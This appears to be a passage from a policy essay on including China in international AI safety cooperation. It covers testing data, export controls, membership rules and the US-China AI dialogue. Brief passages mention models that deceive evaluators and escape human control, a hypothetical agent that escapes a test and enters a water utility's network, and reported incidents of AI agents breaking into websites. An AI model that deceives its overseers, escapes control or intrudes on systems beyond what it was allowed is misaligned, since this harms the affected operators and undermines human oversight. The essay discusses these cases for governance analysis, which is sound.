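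Yet much about the framework suggests a domestic audience. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 released version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the UN meetings a week later, and that the first version led to work on domestic standards. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that version 3.0 also came out at the cybersecurity week, and that research bodies, institutes and companies had helped to draft it. In November 2026 the Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, warned that AI might threaten human survival after an "intelligence explosion". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, though the Qiushi article did not call for slower development.

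Officials may believe what they write about AI safety and still give it little weight compared with economic growth. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers in June trying to catch up in self-improving AI. TC260 warned about self-improving AI in September, but by November Zhipu, the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, was saying that it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

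The evidence suggests that contact gave a few Chinese experts more standing at home and provided the template for CnAISDA. It probably also helped bring loss of control into official documents before Chinese models gave much cause for alarm. By 2026, public incidents and China's own models were reason enough to write about deception and escape, so it is hard to attribute version 3.0 to contact. Contact has had little visible effect on what companies publish or release.

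### How to tell persuasion from social influence

Persuasion and social influence can both produce a framework that mentions loss of control, but they would lead officials and companies to act differently when safety is expensive or when foreigners are not watching.

| What to observe | If China was persuaded | If China wants approval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Companies also run them on models they use only internally | Companies run and publish them mainly around summits |
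| Binding rules | Duties depend on what a model can do, even if the public never uses it | Warnings stay in guidance, with an English translation |
| A dangerous model | The developer delays it and loses sales | The developer releases it with reassuring language |
| Less foreign interest in safety | Work continues | Work fades |

The last of these has already been partly tested. From January 2025 the American government talked more about AI's opportunities than its dangers, and safety got less attention at the Paris summit. TC260's next two frameworks nevertheless covered loss of control more fully than the first. This counts against the idea that China was only trying to please Washington. It is weaker evidence against social influence in general, because China may have seen a chance to impress other governments, especially in developing countries, while the United States was losing interest.

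The mandatory standard on AI agents should be a better test. If it requires developers to check for deception and escape before they use an agent internally, China will have accepted a real constraint on activity that foreign governments can see very little of. If it only repeats that humans should keep the final say, it will add little to the guidance.

Even a strict standard would not show what persuaded regulators, who may have learned more from Kimi K3 than from any foreign scientist. To find out, a researcher would have to do what Checkel did in Ukraine and compare what particular officials wrote before and after they met foreign experts. The researcher could start with the acknowledgements in version 2.0, which, according to Sheehan and Singer, list organisations such as Alibaba and Huawei.

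## What does inclusion put at risk, and what can rivals safely share?

Contact with foreign researchers has had only modest effects on Chinese practice so far, so the case for inclusion depends heavily on how risky it is. Opponents expect joint safety work to make Chinese models more capable and to spread dangerous information. They also expect it to make censorship look respectable, and fear that China will use talks to delay rules or win concessions on chips.

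### Safety work that improves models

Some safety techniques also make a model perform better. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This makes harmful answers less likely and also makes the model more useful to customers.

Testing can have a similar side effect. To find the worst a model can do, evaluators look for ways to bring out its full abilities, and the same methods often work on ordinary tasks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". That instruction improved results on many tasks and is now built into some reasoning models.

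In 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to an AFP report in TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. If the charge is true, the United States should expect that anything useful a Chinese delegate learns will reach Chinese developers. But China had no seat in the Network at the time, and a company does not need to attend safety meetings to copy an American model.

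Other channels have also carried far more knowledge than a safety forum is likely to. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, China has also been the United States' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and a team there introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that greatly advanced AI around the world. Meetings about published test methods add little by comparison. The risk is more serious if delegates share unpublished methods for getting the most out of a model.

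### Leaks of dangerous test data

A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may need detailed questions about making weapons, along with the right answers, and anyone who obtains these has part of a weapons manual. Records of successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, show how to misuse that model. Evaluators would have reason to keep their questions secret even without rivals, because developers may train later models on public questions, and the test will then no longer measure anything useful.

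The Network's members have discussed this problem as "selective disclosure". The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, recommends openness by default. It says evaluators should publish a test's purpose, the model's version and settings, and any conflicts of interest, as well as the methods and uncertainty that the Network's agreed practices already cover. It also says they should withhold hazardous questions and jailbreak methods but explain how they built and checked the dataset, perhaps with invented examples.

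The Canadian institute distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. The institute names the Network's members as an example of institutions that could receive jailbreak methods.

If China joined the Network, the other members would have to trust a Chinese institute with the information they share, share less with everyone, or stop treating membership as a sign of trust. The last option may not be a large break with current thinking. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) proposes that even these two institutes withhold some information from the Network and decide case by case whether to share other information.

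### Respectability for censorship

Chinese officials use "safety" to cover political content as well as dangerous abilities. A joint statement that praises safety testing in general terms could therefore help a government present a censorship test as good international practice. Safety and censorship techniques also overlap, so a developer who learns how to make a model reliably refuse questions about nerve gas can use the same training to make it refuse questions about Tiananmen Square.

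Good evidence indicates that China and the United States test AI for different things. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese evaluations focused more on politically sensitive content and less on abilities that matter for national security. One benchmark from CAICT, the state-linked research academy, put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. The Chinese facial recognition proposals at the ITU raised a similar worry about surveillance.

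China censored its chatbots without waiting for foreign approval, so a joint text would probably change little inside the country. It could matter more in countries that buy Chinese systems and want a respectable reason to use the controls that come with them. Censors could use a text about "harmful content", but not one about whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen.

### Delay and bargaining over chips

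A government can join talks to gain time, asking others to delay their rules until the parties agree while its own companies carry on. The nuclear test ban is a partial precedent, since China tested more often during the negotiations, though it eventually signed. Other governments can limit this risk by refusing to make their domestic rules depend on the talks.

Bargaining over chips is a more immediate concern, because the United States has already traded away export controls temporarily. In November 2025 it suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. The American export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026. In return, China suspended new export controls on rare earths for the same period, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

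China won this concession through a trade deal, in exchange for minerals, and did not need an AI safety forum. The episode still shows why Washington might worry about a Chinese offer to cooperate on safety in exchange for chips. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere of the AI dialogue. That may be difficult because He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, who lead the dialogue, also negotiate on trade.

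China, in turn, suspects that "safety" is an excuse for holding it back. Xi's complaint about "overstretching" national security expresses this view, and TC260 lists foreign export controls among the risks of AI. The suspicion has some basis, since Bucknall and colleagues describe the American chip controls as explicitly designed to protect an American lead in AI. But TC260 also warns about models that deceive their evaluators and escape human control, so Chinese experts evidently consider these dangers real.

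### Which research is safest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the kind of work, and that general rules on research with foreigners don't account for this. They consider four ways cooperation could hurt a country. It could advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities. It could help the rival in particular. It could expose other national secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid. It could also give the partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

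They then rate these risks for four areas of research. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used for training. Protocols are agreed procedures, including safety frameworks and definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared software and computers, and evaluations measure what models can do.

| Area | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
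|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly contain what all the parties already know. Nobody has to hand over a model or a secret, although a country may still try to shape the text in its own favour.

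Verification is a relatively safe area for rivals to cooperate on because the parties can agree in advance what they will check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Checking still carries risks, since an inspector in a data centre may notice how its security works, and a partner who helps design the checking tool could build in a way to cheat. The researchers suggest developing such tools openly and paying outsiders who find flaws.

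Shared computers are riskier because a partner can use them for other purposes. Evaluations are riskier because they can involve specialist knowledge of weapons, methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and access to the model. But both areas have safer parts. For example, general testing software such as Britain's Inspect reveals little.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and cover only the risks. The paper deliberately leaves the benefits of each area for later work, but the safest things to share may also be the least useful. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident carries almost no risk, but it makes no model safer unless somebody acts on it. Verification looks more promising because it could let rivals trust a limit without taking each other's word for it, though many of the methods it would need are still immature.

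In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, and the Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too. A technique for stopping an AI model from copying itself might meet the same two conditions.

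### Where the two countries' documents agree

Work that is safe to share is useful only if both sides are interested in it. To find common interests, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 policy and company documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They read the documents in the original languages, marked 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or governance method they described. Two researchers separately judged how much the countries agreed on each topic, then discussed and settled any differences in their judgments. The team left out international declarations because it wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

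Agreement was strong on two risks: users knowing too little about a system, and systems that do not work reliably. It was also strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies, academics and other interested groups. Agreement was only moderate on topics including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations, adversarial testing, external audits and watermarking. Privacy was the only risk with weak agreement, but agreement was also weak on legal liability and on controls over data and computing power.

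Moderate agreement can hide important differences. American documents described outside auditors as desirable, while Alibaba saw them as an option for companies that lacked the staff to do the work themselves. A draft Chinese standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference.

The results are also dated, since the American side relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. On the Chinese side, TC260 has written much more about weapons and loss of control since 2024, so the two sides' documents may now agree more closely on dangerous capabilities. Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure how consistently their readers sorted the passages, and they point out that common ground does not show where talks would do the most good. The two 2025 papers share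 a lead author, Saad Siddiqui, so they are not fully independent.

They advise dividing topics between forums. Governments would discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced models from terrorists and criminals, while standards bodies such as ISO would keep to the safety of commercial products. The government discussions have since come closer to happening. When Washington and Beijing agreed to start their AI dialogue in 2026, Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, TAG24 reported.

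### A joint test for biological weapons

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute want to know whether AI models would help a novice make a biological weapon. They could give one group of volunteers a model and the internet, give a second group only the internet, and set both groups the same harmless tasks as a stand-in for the dangerous ones. The model's effect, or uplift, is the difference between the two groups' success rates, p₁ − p₀. With n people in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

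1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n]

If 30 per cent of people succeed with the model and 20 per cent succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the true uplift could plausibly be zero. With 400 in each group, the margin falls to about 6 points, and the institutes can be fairly confident that the model helped.

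The formula contains no biology, so they can publish it. They also need to agree on it beforehand. Otherwise, one side could run a small study, find no clear effect and declare its model safe. The Network has already published much of the general advice they would need. NAAIMES (2026), the Network's best-practice document, notes that governments and businesses outside the Network will need good measurement too.

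Other parts of the test are more sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of AI developers, sorts information about these evaluations into public, trusted-network and private tiers. The middle tier includes detailed descriptions of threats and methods. A rival government is not a trusted network in this sense, so the partners in a joint test would have to keep more of that material private. One possible division follows.

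| Part | Publish | Exchange in confidence | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | What counts as a novice, as help and as success | The broad kinds of misuse that worry each side | Detailed attack scenarios |
| Statistical method | Group sizes, scoring rules, margins of error | Drafts, before publication | Analysis that reveals a dangerous ability |
| Questions | How experts wrote and checked them, with a harmless example | Harmless biology questions for comparing the two institutes' methods | Hazardous questions and answers |
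| Results | The overall finding and its limits | Early warning that a model has crossed an agreed threshold | Specific weaknesses, except from the developer |
| Model access | The model's name, version and settings | Supervised use of a released model | Unreleased models, the weights of closed models, and versions without safeguards |

Definitions may be the most useful thing to negotiate. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese tests mostly checked whether a model would produce forbidden content, while American policy focused on whether AI made a weapon easier to build than it would be without AI. A model that repeated a textbook could fail the Chinese test and still meet the American standard.

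Each institute would then use its own hazardous questions on its own country's models, and would have to trust the other not to choose easy questions or make little effort to draw out a model's abilities. Both institutes could compare their methods by putting the harmless questions to the same openly available model. If their scores differed by more than chance would explain, they would know that their methods did not match, but agreement would not prove that either side was honest about its secret tests.

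Access would also be uneven. American evaluators can already test the many Chinese models with published weights without permission, but Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with closed American models. China might therefore gain more from supervised access, but it might also see little reason to accept a test in which its own models were easier to examine.

The institutes should also agree beforehand on what they will announce. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that evaluators can reveal more when a model lacks a dangerous ability and less when it has one. But rivals could then infer from a sudden silence which models are dangerous. A short statement in a fixed form, whatever the result, would reveal less.

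### What staying apart cost American companies

Keeping information from a rival can also do damage, as American companies found in standards bodies. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so companies needed a licence to supply it with any goods or technical knowledge covered by American export rules. An American engineer who explained a design at a meeting Huawei attended might therefore break the law.

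Within a week, the government issued a temporary licence that allowed companies to keep working on 5G standards alongside Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) replaced the licence with a lasting exception for low-level technology that companies shared to develop a standard. But the exception applied only to Huawei and its affiliates, and other Chinese organisations on the Entity List attended the same meetings.

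According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), American companies facing this uncertainty "stopped sharing information and data" in international standards bodies. Those bodies also began to see the United States as a less attractive place to meet. Huawei could still take part, so the measure aimed at it reduced American influence instead.

A second rule, in September 2022, extended the exception to many other listed organisations and to some software and encryption technology. It still excluded organisations that the government had listed under certain other provisions, including more than 400 added since June 2020. One commenter expected its lawyers to forbid it from attending any meeting where a listed organisation might be present. Another warned that Chinese companies shut out of shared work might not disclose security flaws they found.

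The third repair, in July 2024, was much broader. It removed low-level technology and software, and certain encryption technology, from the export rules entirely when companies release them for work on a standard that is public or intended for publication. It also clarified that this covers work after publication, such as testing whether products meet the standard. The bureau concluded that the danger of losing American participation "far outweighs" the risk of sharing such material with listed organisations.

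This is good evidence that export rules can drive a country's own experts out of meetings, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The bureau did not count missed meetings or lost proposals. It relied partly on nine relevant comments on the 2022 rule, and companies that comment on export controls usually want them loosened. Still, the bureau enforces the controls, so it had little reason to exaggerate the harm they did.

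The 2024 rule would help American companies discuss a published AI testing standard with listed Chinese companies. It would not clearly cover a confidential exchange about testing AI for biological weapons risks, because the participants would not intend to publish the most sensitive parts. Companies that joined such an exchange might need separate permission, or their lawyers might again tell them not to take part.

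## Under what rules does inclusion help safety cooperation?

A government that wants to work with China on AI safety can choose options between offering a full seat and offering none. It can decide who votes, who sees which papers and how long an arrangement lasts. Political scientists have studied how such choices affect what a group of states can agree on.

### When to keep a group small

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, argue that states design organisations to fit the problems they face. They conjecture that a group will restrict membership when each state would gain by breaking the rules while the others keep them, because restriction lets the group reserve the benefits for states that comply. They also expect restrictions when members are unsure what an applicant wants, since a state that does not mean to cooperate is less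 likely to meet a demanding entry condition. They expect a larger group when the main difficulty is dividing the gains, because a larger group has more to trade.

These conjectures have different implications for different AI safety activities. Nobody gains much by cheating on a shared vocabulary for AI incidents, so there is little reason to exclude a willing state from that work. A promise to delay dangerous models is harder to keep, because a developer that breaks it can take the others' customers. Doubts about China's intentions are a reason to set strict conditions for confidential work in particular.

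Exclusion puts pressure on a state only if the members can keep the benefits to themselves. The Network publishes its guidance, so Chinese developers can use it without China joining. Exclusion also does not protect members from the danger, since a pathogen made with a Chinese model's help would spread to members and non-members alike.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that a group of states often achieves deeper cooperation if the most willing states make deep commitments first and then admit others as they become willing to accept those commitments. A common alternative is to admit every state at the start, agree on something modest and hope to deepen it later. But a reluctant state that is present at the start can hold out for weaker rules, while one that arrives later must choose between the existing rules and staying outside.

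The usual argument is that latecomers reject rules they had no part in writing, and several participants in the workshop before Bletchley applied it to China. China's record is mixed. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, after years of denouncing it as unfair, and it accepted WTO rules that others had written, because it wanted access to their markets. But it did not join the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds, and it founded WAICO, whose rules it helped to write.

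China accepted other states' trade rules when membership was worth a lot to it. An AI safety body has much less to offer, mainly confidential exchanges and some standing. The strategy of Downs and his colleagues therefore looks weaker for AI testing than for trade. A host could make it more likely to work by leaving the rules on some subjects undecided, so that a latecomer accepts the existing rules but helps write the next ones.

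### A worked example

Invented numbers show how much the voting rule matters. Suppose five governments are setting a rule for testing frontier models, and that 10 is the strictest possible rule. The five want strictness of 8, 8, 7, 7 and 6, and companies in their countries do 60 per cent of the world's frontier development. An applicant whose companies do another 30 per cent wants strictness of only 3. Each government accepts any rule that is no stricter than the one it wants. A rough score for the result is

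score = strictness of the rule × share of development that follows it

If the group decides by consensus, the least strict member sets the limit. The five founders agree on 6, for a score of 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. Once the applicant joins, all six can agree only on 3, and the score falls to 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, even though the rule covers much more of the industry. Admission avoids lowering the score only if joining leads the applicant to accept at least 4, because 4 × 0.9 = 3.6.

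That shift would move the applicant a third of the way to the least strict founder's position. The studies of membership found mostly small effects, and the best evidence comes from the EU. A host should not count on a shift of that size from a few meetings a year.

Under majority rule, the median member's view decides. The median is 7 both before and after admission, so the applicant cannot weaken the rule. The score rises from 4.2 to 6.3 if the applicant complies and stays at 4.2 if it ignores the rule. ISO's formal vote, which requires two thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against, gives a result in between. The five founders could pass a rule of 7 over one objection. With the applicant, two of the six members would vote against it, which is more than a quarter, so the group would have to settle for 6.

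| Decision rule | Five founders | Applicant joins and complies | Applicant joins and ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 |
| ISO's formal vote | 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 | 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 |
| Simple majority | 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 | 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 | 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 |

Under ISO's voting procedure, admission helps if more than a third of the applicant's development follows the rule, which is not assured. Majority voting looks safest in the table, but a large country that loses a vote on a voluntary rule can ignore the rule. This is one reason many international bodies prefer consensus.

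The same numbers illustrate the argument for admitting reluctant states late. Suppose the founders first adopt a rule of 6 by consensus and require any newcomer to accept it. If the applicant agrees, the score is 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 instead of 2.7, with the same six states and the same voting rule. Under consensus, the applicant cannot weaken the stricter text without everyone's agreement, but it can block revisions, which is a serious drawback in a field where a test may be out of date within a year.

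The model leaves out a good deal, including what the applicant does on its own while outside. If the applicant's companies already test at a strictness of 3, the starting score is 3.6 + (3 × 0.3) = 4.5, and membership has to move the applicant to 5 for admission by consensus to break even.

The model also assumes that the founders relax their own practice to match a weaker joint text, but they need not. If all five kept testing at 6 after signing a text of 3, they would lose nothing by admitting the new member. Dilution is therefore a bigger danger in a standards body than at a summit. WTO members are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards, so a government that wants to go further than a weak standard may have to justify doing so, while a vague summit declaration leaves it free to do more.

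Multiplying strictness by coverage also treats safety as an average. If a single careless developer can cause a disaster, safety depends most on the least careful one, and admitting China helps only if it changes what Chinese developers do. And the model represents influence as voting, although much of the influence in ISO and ITU comes from drafting standards.

### Observers, tiers and working groups

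Full membership makes most sense where China can't stop the others from acting and where well-staffed competitors attend, which is true of most ISO committees but often not of ITU. Observer status avoids the voting problem. In the example, adding an observer would leave the founders' rule at 6, but coverage would grow only if the observer chose to follow a rule it had no vote on.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed three tiers of membership shortly before the Network first met. Core members would be countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shared, so they would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members would join working groups, see selected material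 and sit in on some decisions without voting. Observers would be institutions, companies or individuals who contributed expertise to particular projects.

The associate tier is mainly for countries whose safety work is just beginning. Adan and colleagues suggest that China could also fit there, because the tier would suit a country that does substantial safety work but that core members hesitate to work with for geopolitical reasons. If members did not want the Chinese government to take part at all, they could admit particular Chinese people and institutions as observers. Adan and colleagues' candidates include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, a governance institute at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They also mention CAICT but note that it is closer to the government because it is part of the industry ministry.

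Their plan limits access by topic as well as by tier. Countries that already exchange intelligence could keep methods for testing national-security risks among themselves, while a wider group worked on ordinary testing practice. Some working groups would be permanent, while others would last only for a single project, such as writing one type of test. Adan and colleagues think the temporary groups would suit Chinese institutions best. If the collaboration went badly, any problems would end with the project, and members would know more when the next project was proposed.

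Short projects also help members judge an applicant's intentions. Koremenos and her colleagues would restrict membership when those intentions are unclear, but a group that never works with the applicant learns little about them. A six-month project requires little of the members and gives them some evidence, though it is limited because a state can behave well in a small project to get into a larger one.

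Tiers also create a status problem. Mukherjee's work suggests that China cooperates more readily with institutions that treat it as the equal of the Western powers. Under this plan it would sit below Kenya, already a Network member, and below a small secretariat in which Britain and the United States would probably hold the permanent places. China might refuse such a seat, or accept it and cite it as evidence that Western countries treat others unfairly. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may feel their formal place does not match their expectations.

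A body could soften this by dropping the ranks and grouping countries only by topic. Every country would belong to some groups and not others, but none would have an inferior title. For example, the United States might stay out of a group on testing in African languages, and China might stay out of one on classified cyber tests. Countries would still soon notice which groups mattered most.

The plan predates CnAISDA, which China could now nominate, but it is still unclear which tier would suit CnAISDA. Its job is to represent China, while some of its member institutions run the tests, so the Network would have to decide whether it wanted a diplomatic representative or an evaluator.

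Adan and colleagues would require AI companies to honour at least their public safety promises before they could become observers. The Network could ask the same of Chinese institutions. A laboratory that wanted to join a working group might first have to publish one evaluation with enough detail for others to repeat it. Under the theory, this is a good entry condition because it is easy to meet for an institution that already does the work and harder for one that doesn't.

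### Cooperation without a seat

Two institutes can run a test together without either joining an organization. They need a short written plan, and neither gains a vote over the other's later work. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of estimating their size. They did not have to settle any wider dispute first, and the results helped the two governments finish the verification terms of a treaty they had signed in 1974.

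A joint AI test on an openly available model would be easier to arrange because neither side would have to enter the other's laboratories. But it would prove less than the scientists' 1988 measurement of a particular explosion, because it would reveal nothing about the unreleased models that worry governments most.

A joint test does not bring any more developers under a common rule, so it would score zero in the worked example. It would become valuable later if the two governments agreed on a limit that depended on test scores.

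Track-two dialogue requires even less of governments. It fits Checkel's conditions for persuasion fairly well, because the meetings are small and private and the participants respect each other's work. The International Dialogues on AI Safety produced statements that went further than anything China has signed as a state. But the scientists who signed them could not commit a ministry or a company to anything, so track-two talks are poorly suited to securing promises. They are most useful for working out ideas that officials are not ready to discuss.

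None of these arrangements helps much in an emergency. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a power company in another, officials need to reach someone with authority within hours, and a direct line between the two governments is better for that than a committee.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks in California the previous November. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again in that format while Biden was president. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

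The talks resumed under President Trump. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that after he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new round on AI safety but announced few details. A month before the summit, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised concern in both countries. Chow reports that at an Asia Society event in San Francisco, Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the American embassy in Beijing, argued for continuing the talks because they let the United States see what China is doing with AI and where it is failing. Chinese officials can learn the same things about the United States.

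The first session took place in September, during a round of trade talks. The commerce ministry said follow-up work would also go through the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Under this arrangement, the dialogue has leaders who meet often and have access to their presidents, but it is also exposed to disputes over tariffs and chips.

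Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two presidents agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". The American fact sheet said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still called the subject AI. The two accounts were otherwise similar, and both said that the dialogue would cover risks and benefits and that the next meeting would be in November.

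Neither account defined an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, addressed the same gap in a commentary carried by Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It suggested that the November session agree on which risks count as major and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. The two sides would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report.

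These details decide whether a channel works. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and enters the network of a Chinese water utility. The company has to notice and tell its own government. An American official then has to decide that the event qualifies, call someone in Beijing who is on duty and can reach the utility, and explain what the agent is doing. The hardest part is to convince the Chinese side that the intrusion is not a deliberate attack. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government would give such an assurance.

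A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, says much will depend on who sits at each end. A technical office that exchanges small reports every month would probably work better in a crisis than a telephone nobody has used.

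On 10 November, Bessent set out American aims for the dialogue. Besides the alert channel, he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times reported. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened rules on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China objected, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the AI talks had survived at least one dispute over chips.

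The most ambitious claim about the Shenzhen meeting concerns military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese account in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but does not mention weapons or military operations.

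Bessent also described the understanding in more than one way. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. He then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much narrower, because it would allow drones to choose their own targets after an officer ordered an attack, and the first would not. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

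The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons covered much less than the 2026 version, but the White House published it. The 2026 version has no agreed wording, so either side could later deny agreeing to a particular limit. The narrow definition of autonomous weapons that China has used in Geneva is a reason to want agreed wording.

Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what these would require or when the two countries would negotiate them. The statement was still a change from September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

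It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. UDN had given the 27th as the date, and on 24 November Gilad Abiri still described the session in Caixin as due that month. Abiri suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December there appeared to be no public account of a meeting on or after the 27th, and no announced decision on what counts as an incident. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

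### Does the channel replace wider forums?

An incident channel between the two largest AI powers would add to the existing bodies by doing what no other forum can. Two governments can also agree on a definition faster than ten or 193 can.

AI incidents also affect countries other than the United States and China. The Straits Times reports that the websites OpenAI's agents broke into in 2026 included an Australian government data portal. A direct line between the US and Chinese governments would not have warned the Australian government. Other governments also use American and Chinese models, so they have an interest in how the two countries decide whether a model is safe to release.

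The United States and China seem to differ on how far to involve other countries. VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. According to the commentary on Wallstreetcn, the talks should let more countries be heard, which fits China's preference for the UN. If the dialogue becomes the main place for discussing tests before release, the Network's other members could find that its two most important subjects, American and Chinese models, are being discussed elsewhere.

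That has not happened yet, because the dialogue has published no definitions or testing methods that could compete with the Network's. It may never happen. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If the two sides do agree on what an incident is, they could share the definition with the Network and the UN dialogue and offer other governments the same alerts. Whether they do so will show whether the channel is starting to support those wider efforts or compete with them.

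### What a host could check first

A host can judge each activity separately. China might be a suitable partner for a project on the statistics of testing but not for one on hazardous biology questions. Conditions 2 to 4 below protect the other members from harm, and a host should always insist on them. The other conditions have more to do with whether the work will achieve anything, so a host could relax some of them for a cheap, low-risk meeting.

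1. China's participation would change who uses the result or improve the result itself. If Chinese developers would read the finished guidance anyway, the host needs another reason to invite China, such as its evaluators' knowledge of Chinese-language models.

2. The other members can publish without China's consent, as the ministers did in Seoul, and China cannot reopen settled rules on its own.

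3. The activity involves nothing that the host would refuse to give the Chinese government. Inviting a university scientist instead of an official does not meet this condition, because the scientist may have to report what he learned.

4. Enough competent people from other countries will attend, read the Chinese proposals and object to the weak ones. ITU's neglected study groups show what can happen otherwise.

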